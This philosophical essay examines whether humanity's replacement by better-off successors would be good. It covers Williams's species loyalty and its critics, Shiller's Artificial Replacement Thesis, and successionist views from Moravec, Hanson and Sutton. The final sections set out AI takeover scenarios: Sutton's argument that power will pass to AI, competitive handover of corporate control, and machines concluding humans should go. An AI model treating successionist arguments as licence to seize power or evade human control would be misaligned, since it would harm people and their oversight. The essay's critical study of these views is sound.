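Grau thinks this reply misses the point. Williams says explicitly that he is taking the simplest version of the model, and Grau believes the argument applies to the other versions too. He argues that anyone resembling a human being who took on all that suffering would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would make mankind happy if it required torturing one small child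 to death, and Alyosha says he wouldn't. Grau suspects that philosophers who talk about calmly weighing the world's pains have never tried to imagine feeling them.

Williams may be right about that, but it doesn't follow that impartiality is a mistake. A nurse who felt every patient's pain as her own would soon be unable to work. That is a good reason not to put her in charge of the ward, but it doesn't justify giving more morphine to the patients she likes. A rule about who needs what makes the ward fair, and she can follow it without feeling much. A utilitarian can likewise give up the observer and keep the principle that like interests count equally. Sidgwick, who mostly compares goods and expects people to look after those close to them, would have to change very little.

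Savulescu points to Singer as someone who tries to care about all suffering. Grau answers that recognising a duty to care equally is different from feeling equal care. That is true, but impartial morality may only ever have required people to recognise the duty and send money. The thought experiment shows that nobody could live with equal sympathy for all who suffer, and that we needn't be ashamed of loving some people more than others, but it doesn't show that our sympathies determine which outcome would be better or who has the stronger claim to help.

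### The aliens who know better

Other intelligent beings could have a standpoint distinct from both ours and that of the cosmos. Williams imagines technologically advanced aliens who live by rules and can discuss those rules with us. If they simply want to destroy us, the case is ethically easy, because we defend ourselves without debating their rights. It is also fairly easy if they help us in ways we recognise as help.

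But they might be kind, reasonable and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They might have found that too much cultural independence leads to disorder, and therefore propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects that some humans would collaborate and others would resist. He compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending their identity against a larger group that wants to absorb them. They would call on everyone to defend humanity, and this would be an ethical appeal, because loyalty to one's group is an ethical idea even if "Basque" and "human" are not.

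For Williams the main lesson is that loyalty to our species is an idea we already have. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. The idea also explains why we don't check each human being against a list of qualifications, since the loyalty people owe their comrades doesn't normally depend on passing a test.

He then makes the aliens' proposal harsher. If the collaborators rely on moral principles that any rational being could accept, those principles might imply only that the two species should leave each other alone. But the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, might conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams claims that if believers in universal principles hesitated to agree, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't, by their own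 standards, one more self-serving prejudice, though he doesn't claim that the aliens would be right or that these believers would have to agree with them. He says the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied that he is on the side that does what is right. In the passage Grau quotes, Singer calls it far-fetched to suppose that a well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing us. But if there were none, he thinks we should have the courage to reject the instinct to stand by our own tribe. Savulescu argues that people could still resist out of self-interest, which may give them reasons even when morality is against them. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether a universal moralist could defend resistance on moral grounds. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives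 "rather than continue the human line".

Williams therefore predicted his opponents' answers fairly well, but readers disagree about whether the answers are embarrassing. Those who find Singer's reply appalling will think it refutes his ethics, while Singer thinks his ethics requires it. Grau attributes this disagreement to a difference in sensibility that argument may never remove.

There are more positions available than the two Williams's question suggests. The aliens in the last version of the story intend to get rid of people who have done them no wrong. Someone could object that every person, human or alien, has a right not to be killed, and that nobody may override it to improve the universe. She would then be resisting the aliens on a principle that applies equally to them, without appealing to species. So the story is a serious problem for utilitarians, who must let a large enough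 benefit outweigh the killing, but a much smaller one for people who believe in universal rights.

That reply doesn't work in the opening choice, because the newcomers violate nobody's rights. A person who still thinks humanity's disappearance would be a loss needs to appeal to something like the loyalty Williams describes.

### How much loyalty could justify

In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, McMahan argues that species loyalty can justify very little. He accepts that special relations strengthen our reasons to benefit and protect people. A father has more reason to buy medicine for his own daughter than for a stranger's, but he has just as much reason not to kill the stranger's daughter as his own. Similarly, if belonging to the same species is a significant relation, it could justify helping a severely disabled human before an animal with comparable capacities,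 but it couldn't make tormenting the animal much more acceptable.

McMahan also argues that the extra weight should depend on how significant the relation is. On his view, parenthood adds a lot, but shared citizenship adds little when one person is deciding which of two strangers to help. He places shared species at the weak end of the range, next to shared race, and complains that Williams never asks where it belongs.

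McMahan reads the lecture as a defence of eating meat. He had become a vegetarian before he studied philosophy, and for years he assumed that Williams must have good arguments on the other side. He first read the lecture shortly after Williams died, and was profoundly disappointed. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) says that McMahan and Singer have both misunderstood the lecture, and connects it with Williams's criticisms of moral theory. Parts of the lecture support her reading. Williams says that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals, although he thinks they condemn them within the wrong framework. Grau, who defends the lecture, finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing.

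McMahan's distinction between helping and harming doesn't refute Williams if he wasn't trying to justify harming animals, but it does supply a limit that his account badly needs. Williams knows that group loyalties have produced lies and violence, and he says that some of the objections to them also apply to loyalty to our species, but he gives no rule for telling good loyalty from bad. With McMahan's distinction, we can say that humans may spend their own money on keeping humanity going even when the newcomers could make better use of it, but may not poison the newcomers to make room for themselves.

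McMahan's other argument is less convincing here, because his examples are about helping one individual instead of another. Loyalty to a group can also mean wanting the group to continue, and a person can have either kind of loyalty without the other. A Dane may be as ready to lend money to a Swede as to another Dane and still care very much that there are Danes in two hundred years. Williams's comparison with the Basques concerns this second kind of loyalty. Shared humanity might give a stranger only a weak claim on my help, and the end of humanity might still matter to me more than almost anything.

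McMahan could answer that we would worry about a man who cared that much about the continuation of his *race*, and that caring that much about one's species is no better. It would be more natural to compare humanity with a nation or a culture, whose members share songs, jokes, a language and memories of their past. But if the loyalty is to these shared things, it isn't exactly loyalty to a species, and it would give us less reason to mind if some other kind of being kept them alive.

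### Reasons and what people care about

These disagreements stem from one about what it takes for someone to have a reason. Williams had argued in *Internal and External Reasons* that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motives. Philosophers call such reasons *internal*. An *external* reason would be one she had whatever her motives were, and Williams denied that any exist.

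Savulescu believes in external reasons, which he calls value-based. He thinks the badness of someone's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we disapprove of the pain. He objects that Williams's view rules nothing out, since on that view parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to.

Grau calls this a caricature. In Williams's sense, a person's motivations include her loyalties, her habits of feeling and the projects she is committed to, as well as her present desires. Deliberation can also use imagination and change what she wants. A father who is bored by his son might begin to care if he thought properly about the boy's loneliness and remembered his own. In that case he already has a reason to pay attention to his son, even though he doesn't yet want to. But sound reflection might never move another father. Williams has to say that this man has no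 reason to care for his child, however severely we judge him, and many people find that impossible to accept.

In Walker's interview *Peter Singer*, Singer puts Kant, Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among those who think that reasons for action are objective, and Hume, John Mackie and A. J. Ayer among those who don't. He has found it hard to choose between the two sides. According to Nagel, Singer took from his teacher R. M. Hare the view that to make a moral judgment is to say what one would want everyone to do in similar circumstances, whichever person's place one occupied. This leads to counting everybody's preferences equally. But Hare thought that reason doesn't require anyone to make moral judgments or act on them, and Singer has written that it doesn't require giving money to people in great need. In *The Expanding Circle*, however, Singer suggested that any rational being can come to see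 that its own interests are no more important than the similar interests of others.

What Singer can say to a woman who is loyal to humanity depends on whether he follows Hume and Hare or Sidgwick. If he follows Hume and Hare, he can tell her that her preference isn't a moral judgment in their sense. She can reply that she would rather be loyal, and he has no ground for calling her irrational, which is close to what Williams wanted. If he follows Sidgwick, he can tell her that she is mistaken, because another being's good gives her a reason whatever she feels. Nagel thinks Sidgwick's view suits Singer better. People who read Singer and stop eating meat seem to change what they want because they notice an inconsistency in how they treat human and animal pain.

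External reasons wouldn't be enough for Singer, though. Grau points out that some of them, if any exist, might be reasons for humans to care about humanity. If a mother has a reason to love her child even when she doesn't, humans might have a similar reason to want their own kind to continue. Nagel takes a reason-based view of morality but suspects that the true principles would combine impartiality with respect for each person's own life. So Singer has to show that there are reasons independent of what we care about and that they leave no room for special concern for humans.

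### Someone who isn't loyal

A woman considering the opening choice might grieve that there will be no more human beings, even though the newcomers will live better and know more. If Williams is right about reasons, she can say so without claiming that humans are the finest creatures in the universe, and nobody has shown that she is confused. Singer would still call her feeling tribal, but he would need an external reason to show that she is mistaken.

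The other feels no such loyalty to humanity. She loves music and kindness, and would be delighted for the Earth to pass to kinder beings who were also better musicians. Williams could ask her to think again, in case she cares more about humanity than she realises. Grau suggests that many of our practices express a concern for humans that we can't reduce to respect for reason or feeling. He borrows Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's that a child has a right to learn language but even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't. Savulescu takes the withdrawal of feeding tubes from patients with severe brain damage as a sign that we value persons and not humans as such. Grau doubts that it shows this, and a family may well stop treatment because they love the patient. But even if most people are loyal to humanity, this woman may have thought about these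 practices and found that she isn't. If Williams asks which side she is on, she can answer that it isn't humanity's, and on his own account of reasons he then has none to give her for changing sides.

Williams also doesn't show that the first woman must keep her present reactions. He says that we can reflect on our reactions and to some extent change them. If her grandchildren came to admire the newcomers and stopped minding whether humanity continued, Williams could regret this, but he couldn't say that they had overlooked a fact. The newcomers might have a loyalty of their own, with as much right to it as she has to hers, and Williams leaves no higher standard for deciding between them.

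He also doesn't say how much her loyalty should weigh against the better lives the newcomers would lead. Grau expressly leaves this open. He defends only the claim that being human can count morally, and accepts that a nonhuman could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's. This is much weaker than the claim that humanity's survival comes first.

Williams ends by warning that people who hope to justify every aspect of humanity before a higher court will either deceive themselves or come to hate what they are. This is probably partly true and may describe a few of those who look forward to our replacement. But the second woman needn't hate anybody. A teacher who loves her school can still be glad, when she retires, that her successor is a better teacher.

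## The argument for replacing humanity with better-off successors

Derek Shiller thinks that humanity may soon have a reason to make way early for better-off successors. In his 2017 article, he argues that once we can build creatures whose lives go much better than ours, we should let them have the planet. He bases this on how well their lives would go, not on what they might achieve.

### What the successors would be like

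One of Shiller's two assumptions is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. They could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and see the beauty of a theorem. He admits that this requires them to be conscious, but he doesn't try to prove that they could be.

He also thinks we could fairly easily design successors without our worst traits. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, so our joints ache, we want things we can't have, and we are cruel to one another. In his view, an intelligent being needn't be like this, and our successors could be wise, caring, good-humoured and always healthy.

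Designers of better-off successors would need to know which traits make a life go well, as well as how to engineer them. A team that thought pleasure was all that mattered would build different creatures from a team that followed Aristotle. Designers could leave out dementia without a complete theory of the good life, but a life without obvious evils may still be rather empty.

### From not harming to improving

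The main moral premise, the *Future Beneficence Principle*, is that we should make the lives of later generations much better whenever we can do so at a "comparatively low cost". Shiller derives it from the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, under which we shouldn't make ourselves better off if this would lower the welfare of future generations by far more. Both principles apply even if our choice changes who will exist.

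The clause about who will exist deals with a well-known puzzle. A decision to go on burning coal affects where people work and whom they marry, so after a century or two the people alive will not be the same people who would otherwise have lived. If their lives are hot and poor but still worth living, the decision hasn't made them worse off, since without it they wouldn't have existed. Most of us still think the decision was wrong. Shiller asks why, if we shouldn't make the future worse, we shouldn't also take opportunities to make it better at little sacrifice.

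Someone might say that making the future worse is doing harm, whereas failing to improve it merely allows people to have worse lives. He finds this distinction suspect and thinks its appeal comes from a different idea, that intended harms are worse than foreseen ones, but neither of his principles concerns intentions. Someone might say instead that we mustn't lower people's well-being but needn't raise it. But no particular future person has a level of well-being for us to lower, because our choices determine who will exist. So a ban on lowering well-being can only mean that we mustn't choose a worse-off population when we could have a better-off one, which already requires us to choose the better-off one.

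He adds that most important policies will harm some future people and benefit others. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything, so the benefits must count too.

This last argument proves less than he needs. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the operation will do more good than harm, but it doesn't follow that she must operate on everybody who would benefit. Benefits can justify the harms that come with them without creating a duty to produce more benefits.

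A middle position is that we owe future people good lives but not the best possible ones, just as a host must give his guests enough to eat but needn't serve the finest dinner he can afford. On this view, burning the coal is wrong because it leaves people with poor lives, while having human children is fine as long as their lives are good. Shiller could respond with the example of a company that makes future lives merely good instead of wonderful to save a few pounds. Most people would condemn the company, so perhaps we sometimes owe future people more than good lives.

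To disagree with him on this point, one must hold that it matters which future would have come about by default. He doubts that this makes sense when the future depends so heavily on our own choices. But humans will go on having children unless a great many of them decide not to. That looks like a default, and people who follow it don't obviously take anything away from anyone.

### Choosing the best child

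Shiller finds a parallel in the ethics of reproduction. Under Julian Savulescu's principle of *procreative beneficence*, parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one whose life they expect to go best. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, people often cite this principle in support of screening that scores embryos on many genes at once. Shiller sees no reason to restrict the choice to human embryos, since being made of silicon is morally irrelevant if an artificial child would have a better life.

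If replacing humanity with happier beings would be good at all, the benefit would be *impersonal*. Happier beings would exist instead of humans, but no human would be happier. *Drugs, genes and screens* considers a similar case, in which a couple test their embryos for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and have a healthy boy. The test didn't make him better off, since without it they would have had a different child. The benefit is that a child with a better life exists instead of one with a worse life.

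Shiller doesn't rely on Savulescu's principle alone, because a lasting utopia, if we could set one up, would benefit every later generation, not just the next one. This makes the case for replacement much stronger.

In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) agrees that procreative beneficence would require us to have only artificial children and eventually leave the world to them. He rejects the principle because he thinks it demands too much of parents, whose own happiness also matters. He prefers a principle of *parental responsibility*, on which parents should try to give a child a good life but not necessarily the best one available. This applies the middle position to families, so a couple who could raise a happy human daughter would do nothing wrong by having her, even if an artificial daughter would be happier.

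Balistreri notes that if artificial people became common and outperformed humans at everything, humans might lose their jobs and social roles, and their lives might no longer be good enough. Responsible parents would then have a reason to prefer artificial children after all. But this would be a strange argument for replacement, since the artificial people would have caused the problem.

### The thesis and its limits

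Shiller concludes that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He calls this conclusion the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*.

He rules out massacre, suicide and forcing the change on people who don't want it. Instead, a whole generation might have artificial children rather than human ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the last. He doesn't say that anyone should stop people from having human children. He claims that replacing ourselves is the good and decent thing for us to do as a species, but he leaves open whether it is a duty and allows that we may do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are.

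With these limits, the plan would probably never be completed. If people may go on having human children, some will, and in a few centuries their descendants could number in the millions. The plan would need nearly universal agreement, and he gives nobody permission to overrule the people who refuse.

In a footnote, Shiller considers a stronger thesis, which he finds about as plausible, that we should also replace all other animal life on Earth. Wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives, and replacing these with lives of optimal well-being seems good to him. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, also wants us to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction, but he thinks this would be the best thing that could happen to the rest of life on the planet. Someone who would give up humanity for the sake of nature has reason to be wary of Shiller's argument, because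 if the aim is to have better-off creatures, other animals are as replaceable as people.

### A worked example

Suppose that one unit of resources supports either one human at welfare 60 or ten successors at welfare 90 each, where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. The *total view* adds up everyone's welfare, so it favours the successors by 900 to 60. The *average view*, which divides that total by the number of individuals, also favours them, by 90 to 60.

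On a strict *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. Neither the next humans nor the successors exist yet, so nobody gains or loses whichever we create. On this view, we have no reason to replace humanity, and we have a reason against it only if someone alive minds.

The last humans may pay a price, however. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and compare what happens over two generations.

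| Who lives | Total welfare | Average welfare | Change for the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 60, then 100 humans at 60 | 12,000 | 60 | None |
| 100 humans at 60, then 1,000 successors at 90 | 96,000 | 87 | None |
| 100 humans at 40, then 1,000 successors at 90 | 94,000 | 85 | Each loses 20 |
| 100 humans at −300, then 1,000 successors at 90 | 60,000 | 55 | Each loses 360 |

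In the third row, the last humans are lonely and have less to look forward to. The total and the average hardly change, but replacement is now worse on the person-affecting view, because real people lose and nobody gains. In the fourth row, the last humans live in agony. On the total view, replacement is still better. On the average view, it is worse over two generations, but another 1,000 successors in a third generation would raise the average to 71 and make replacement better again.

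So neither the total nor the average view protects the last humans in the way Shiller promises. That protection depends on the words "comparatively low cost", which are ambiguous. Even the agony would count as a low cost when compared with the benefit to enough generations of happy successors, but not when compared with what the last humans would otherwise have. Shiller probably means the second comparison, since he says that extinction would have to take place in relative comfort. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes what could happen without such a limit: if only pleasure and pain mattered, and a superintelligent machine recognised this and acted on it, building the machine would doom us.

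Shiller expects the last humans to be happy enough, because they would have one another and their artificial children for company. Balistreri is less sure that the children would provide it. A human baby needs its parents for years and grows attached to them, but a machine that was cleverer than its makers and could look after itself from the start might see them as complete strangers.

The last humans might also feel that their work had lost its point. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in which you live a normal life but know that all human life will end thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks many of your projects would come to seem worthless. You might see little point in looking for a cure for cancer, for example. Danaher argues that artificial offspring who shared enough of our values could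 carry on the chain of generations and keep our lives meaningful. Unlike Shiller, who recommends creating successors for their own sake, Danaher recommends it for ours. If he is right, the last humans could lose little by being replaced, provided their successors cared about the same things.

People who doubt that happy lives are worth creating may have another reason to stop having human children. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* describes the widely held view that we have reasons to prevent miserable lives but apparently none to create happy ones. This view counts against having more human children, since some of them will have miserable lives, but it gives no reason to build successors. Teo (2025) argues in *From Abstinence to Assistance* that taking the harms of existence seriously supports procreative beneficence. Someone convinced by this might at least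 prefer artificial children if they would suffer less.

The total view also has a consequence that many of its supporters dislike. If the same unit of resources could support 1,000 minds at welfare 1, their total of 1,000 would exceed the ten happy successors' 900. This is a version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that it clashes with many people's intuitions, including Parfit's. Shiller's thesis doesn't support creating those minds, because it requires successors to have significantly better lives. But someone who accepted the thesis because of the total view would later have to replace the happy successors with the 1,000 minds. The average view avoids this result, but it implies that one successor at 90 is better than a billion humans at 60.

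*Eigenism* (2026) tries to block replacement by such crowds. It gives individuals more moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to their community, and it makes interchangeable minds share the credit for what they have in common. Trillions of generic AI systems would therefore count for much less than the same number of distinct minds. This may be attractive when we are deciding whom to create, but if a thousand identical minds already existed and were suffering, it would be callous to treat them as only slightly more than one. The proposal also does little to block replacement by successors who differ from one another, the kind Shiller prefers.

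### Three objections

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes our lives better by giving us something to overcome. He accepts this up to a point, but replies that we could give the successors imperfections too. If it were good for them to die, have gambling problems or fail repeatedly at love, we could design them that way. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had just the right amount of misery. We don't behave as if we did, since parents don't, for example, teach their children to mismanage money to make them value solvency more later.

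The point about coincidence is convincing, but designing the imperfections is more troubling. A man too insecure to keep a partner can blame his genes or his upbringing, but a successor who learned that an engineer had chosen her insecurity would have someone to complain to, even if the insecurity improved her life on the whole. Her struggles might also mean less to her, as a man might be less proud of rescuing someone if he learned that his friends had staged the accident.

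A second objection is that we could use technology to improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair. That prediction may be wrong, but he adds that even perfect humans would need food, land and living space, and successors might need far less. In the example, suppose medicine raised human welfare from 60 to 90. The two outcomes would then be equally good on the average view, but the successors would still be ahead on the total view, by 900 to 90. So the reply about resources works only for people who think it is better to have more happy lives, and many people who want human lives to go well don't think that.

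The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He makes four replies:

- Successors could be more varied than humans, who mostly share the same kind of body and the same goals.
- Humans have done great damage to natural diversity, and a successful artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature.
- It may be unfair to create beings with worse lives merely to add variety.
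- We could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

The first reply helps only if a person values variety in general. Someone who would miss blue whales wouldn't feel much better if she were offered a wider range of robots. The second reply is hard to reconcile with the footnote about animals, since the restored wilderness would be full of the lives that he thinks it would be good to replace. The last two replies are also hard to combine, because if it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, it is unfair to keep the human communities going for that purpose. Balistreri similarly argues that it would be wrong to bring people into the world merely because their presence might teach intelligent machines humility, especially if those people couldn't hope for a good life.

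Small communities would also save much less than they seem to. A few thousand people in a valley might preserve the species, but human civilisation would be over, because they couldn't maintain thousands of languages, run a particle accelerator or support many novelists. Nick Bostrom's compromise, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* calls astonishing, is much more generous, because it would make the Milky Way a preserve for humans.

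### Where a sceptic can resist

Shiller concedes that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio*, finding the conclusion so unacceptable that they infer a premise is false. He names three points they might resist. One is the claim that we can create artificial minds and could know we had done so. He finds doubt about this very reasonable, especially about whether we could know, but the doubt does not settle the moral question, and better theories of the mind might remove it.

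They might say instead that human value isn't easy to replace. He can't see what would be irreplaceable except perhaps our naturalness, and he thinks it is ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. Or they might say that we owe future generations very little, which he calls an extreme view that few people hold.

Shiller leaves too little room for the second kind of resistance. Naturalness is a weak ground for it, but a civilisation's history is a stronger one, and G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even if we could replace them with better ones. Shiller treats attachment to our species as a bias like favouring one's own race. This assumes that the attachment needs an impartial justification, which Williams denies. The middle position on what we owe the future also gives grounds for resisting replacement, and it isn't extreme. Someone who holds it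 can care a great deal about her descendants and still think that good human lives are enough.

### Inquiry in place of welfare

The argument works equally well with inquiry in place of welfare, so it also applies to someone who puts human civilisation first because it inquires. Suppose that one unit of resources supports either one human who inquires fairly well or ten artificial minds who inquire much better. If we should greatly improve future inquiry whenever we can do so at little sacrifice, we should give the resources to the artificial minds. On the carrier reading, humans mattered because they carried inquiry, and the artificial minds would carry it better. She can't object that humans would disappear, because their disappearance wouldn't reduce what she values most.

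She may also reach this conclusion sooner than Shiller does, because she needs successors who are good inquirers, while he needs them to be happy and kind. Miserable or quarrelsome successors would do if their discoveries were deep enough, and they might not even have to be conscious. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) say that unconscious machines can pursue knowledge, probably more effectively than we can. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, doubts that this would be worth much. It imagines unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, advancing every field with no conscious observer to notice. A defender of inquiry can share this doubt and insist on conscious inquirers, but she would still reach the same conclusion once such successors existed.

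If she gives inquiry lexical priority, she also no longer limits how much the last humans may suffer. Their comfort would count only if two ways of going extinct produced exactly the same amount of inquiry. She can restore the limit by giving inquiry a finite weight or by adding a duty not to harm people, but neither change would give her a reason to oppose humanity dwindling painlessly.

She has one reply that someone who only adds up welfare can't give, which is that inquiry benefits from variety. Ten people enjoying the same concert have more enjoyment between them than one, but ten mathematicians who prove the same theorem haven't made ten discoveries. Humans might ask questions that never occurred to their successors. This is a good reason to keep some humans at work, but only while their questions add something. A university might likewise keep an eccentric research group, then close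 it once other departments took up its ideas.

### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça start from the value of humans rather than the quality of their successors. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them. They consider an artificial successor only for a case where climate change, incurable viruses or something similar is about to end humanity and nothing can stop it.

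Humanity might then build humanoid robots that learned to imitate particular people. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to replace her sick daughter if the girl dies. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and would preserve only part of what is valuable in human life. But the robots could keep human knowledge for any aliens who came to Earth, and might one day restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

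In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects to a critic who associated this proposal with "digital eugenics". He says that he and Lavazza advocate neither human extinction nor replacement by superior artificial descendants. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* describes the proposal as an insurance policy, which seems fair, since people who insure against a loss don't usually want it to happen. The commentary also asks whether the money would be better spent on preventing extinction.

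It is harder to see what would stop Lavazza and Vilaça from accepting replacement before a disaster. They support their claim about human value with Kahane's argument about being alone in the universe, but that argument doesn't count against an equal successor. A successor might also be sentient, conscious and rational. If engineers could build conscious robots whose society would be more just and less violent than ours, Shiller would ask why we should wait for a disaster.

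One possible answer is that if a person has "absolute" value, we can't make up for losing her by producing two others. But this protects existing individuals, and a gradual dwindling of humanity kills none of them. To oppose such a dwindling, Lavazza and Vilaça would have to hold that humanity as a whole is irreplaceable as a bearer of value, and their list of features doesn't show that.

Even as insurance, the plan requires a decision about what is best in humanity. A machine-learning algorithm would choose which people to copy and which traits to pass on, because humans would probably never agree in time. But people would still have to choose the algorithm's training data and goal, and they would disagree about those just as they had about the successors. For example, someone who ranked inquiry highest would want it to look for good scientists, while someone who ranked kindness highest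 would want good nurses.

### Machines whose values nobody can shape

Shiller finds something selfish in the fear that artificial minds will end our species. Balistreri thinks we may have good reason not to create artificial persons at all. We couldn't use them as tools, because programming a person to enjoy serving us would still be slavery. They might also decide that the world would be better without humans.

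Balistreri thinks it would be wrong to program good values into a machine that is a person, even as a precaution, since this would deprive it of the chance to choose its own life. Education is acceptable because a pupil can later criticise and reject what she has learned. But because pupils can do this, education may not work on minds that are much cleverer than their teachers. He concludes that if we can't expect to shape machines' values through education and example, we may have to prevent them from becoming persons.

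This is a problem for Shiller's second assumption, which requires designers to make successors caring and loyal. If designers may only educate their successors, the successors might turn out no better than we are. Shiller could reply that human children don't choose their temperament either, and that a naturally kind person is as free as a naturally cruel one. This reply seems right about broad temperament, but less so about detailed goals such as making humans comfortable.

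Prevention wouldn't wrong the machines, because a machine that never becomes a person has no life to miss. On the total view, however, it might mean giving up an enormous good. Suppose the 1,000 successors in the example have an even chance of living at welfare 90 or at −90, because nobody can control how they will treat one another. Their expected total is 0, compared with a fairly safe 6,000 for 100 humans, so prevention is clearly better. But if the chance of the good outcome rose to only 54%, their expected total would be 7,200, and on the total view we should take the risk. People who find that reckless have a reason to doubt the total view, or to give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes.

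The machines might also reject our values because theirs are better. Balistreri discusses the philosopher Regina Rini, who thinks we should let intelligent machines reform morality even if they reach conclusions we find repugnant. He replies that if they are like teenagers, as she suggests, we have a duty to guide them. That is sensible if we know better than they do. But if they know better and rightly conclude that we should make way, he would need something like Williams's loyalty to humanity to defend stopping them.

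## Those who welcome AI as an heir and their critics

Shiller's case for replacing humanity rests on welfare, but many technologists have reached similar conclusions for other reasons. *Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. Some of its supporters say that AI systems would be our descendants, some say that nobody can stop them from taking over, and some say that they would be better than we are. None of these claims implies the others. For example, AI systems could be our descendants and be certain to take over, but still be worse than we are.

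### Children of the mind

In passages that Truthdig quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec writes that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competition, because the creatures they produced are building machines that will replace them. He thinks we should welcome this because the machines will be "the children of our minds", which is the best-known image of AI as humanity's descendant.

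The image of AI as humanity's child is attractive because most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did. But parents expect to die anyway, and they don't usually expect their children to kill them. The image also makes it easy to forget that humans already have children. A couple with a daughter might not welcome a robot that takes over her inheritance, even if they helped build it.

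The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI systems are literally our descendants. In the Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that the word is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, where a thing's descendants are later things that resemble it because of its influence and tend to produce more like themselves. This can happen through culture as well as DNA, so a novelist whose book leads other people to write similar books has descendants too. AI systems count because they are inheriting as much of our culture as they can. Hanson adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

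He admits that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles along, those pebbles are technically your descendants too. Being a descendant in this sense therefore can't matter much morally, so he has to say which descendants deserve indulgence. He chooses those that inherit most from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread. But human children are among our other descendants, so an AI system that displaced them would fail the third test, and it would be living alongside them as a rival.

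Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, thinks we can choose whether AI systems are our kin. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we could call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they aren't us and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship would be little help in deciding whether to welcome them, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Patel is right, and kinship is even less help if it is a choice, because we would have to decide whether the machines deserved our place before we knew whether to call them our children.

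*Why I am not a successionist* states a preference for a future in which "our actual descendants" spread more slowly and enjoy less total good over one that belongs to better AI systems, and it doesn't present this preference as a choice. It mentions the objection that someone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should apparently also welcome an accurate but much faster simulation of the same process. This might be a good reason to accept simulated descendants who came from us step by step, but it isn't a reason to accept a machine that engineers designed from scratch.

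### Whether anyone could stop it

In the same interview, Sutton gives a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

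He concludes that power will pass to AI systems, or to people who have used AI to augment themselves. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report of a lecture in Singapore, he predicts that superintelligent agents will take several decades to develop.

The second and third steps are plausible. The first shows that stopping would be difficult, but governments that agree on little have sometimes given up a profitable technology, as they did with the chemicals that destroyed ozone in the atmosphere's ozone layer. The last step is doubtful as stated. The most intelligent people in a country rarely govern it, and Sutton himself says that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs.

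In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, offers a better reason for the last step. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they will have a powerful incentive to hand over control because of competition from other companies. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines more than people, even if nobody wants that. But the outcome depends on competition, which laws can restrain. Ball doesn't call it a positive vision, so he can agree with much of Sutton's forecast without welcoming it.

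Humans could lose power without being exterminated. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that when Sutton spoke in Toronto in 2023, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for ways to avoid dominance. This is only mildly reassuring, because people have driven many species to extinction unintentionally by clearing the land they lived on. Sutton's argument implies that the machines will gain resources, so they could do the same to us.

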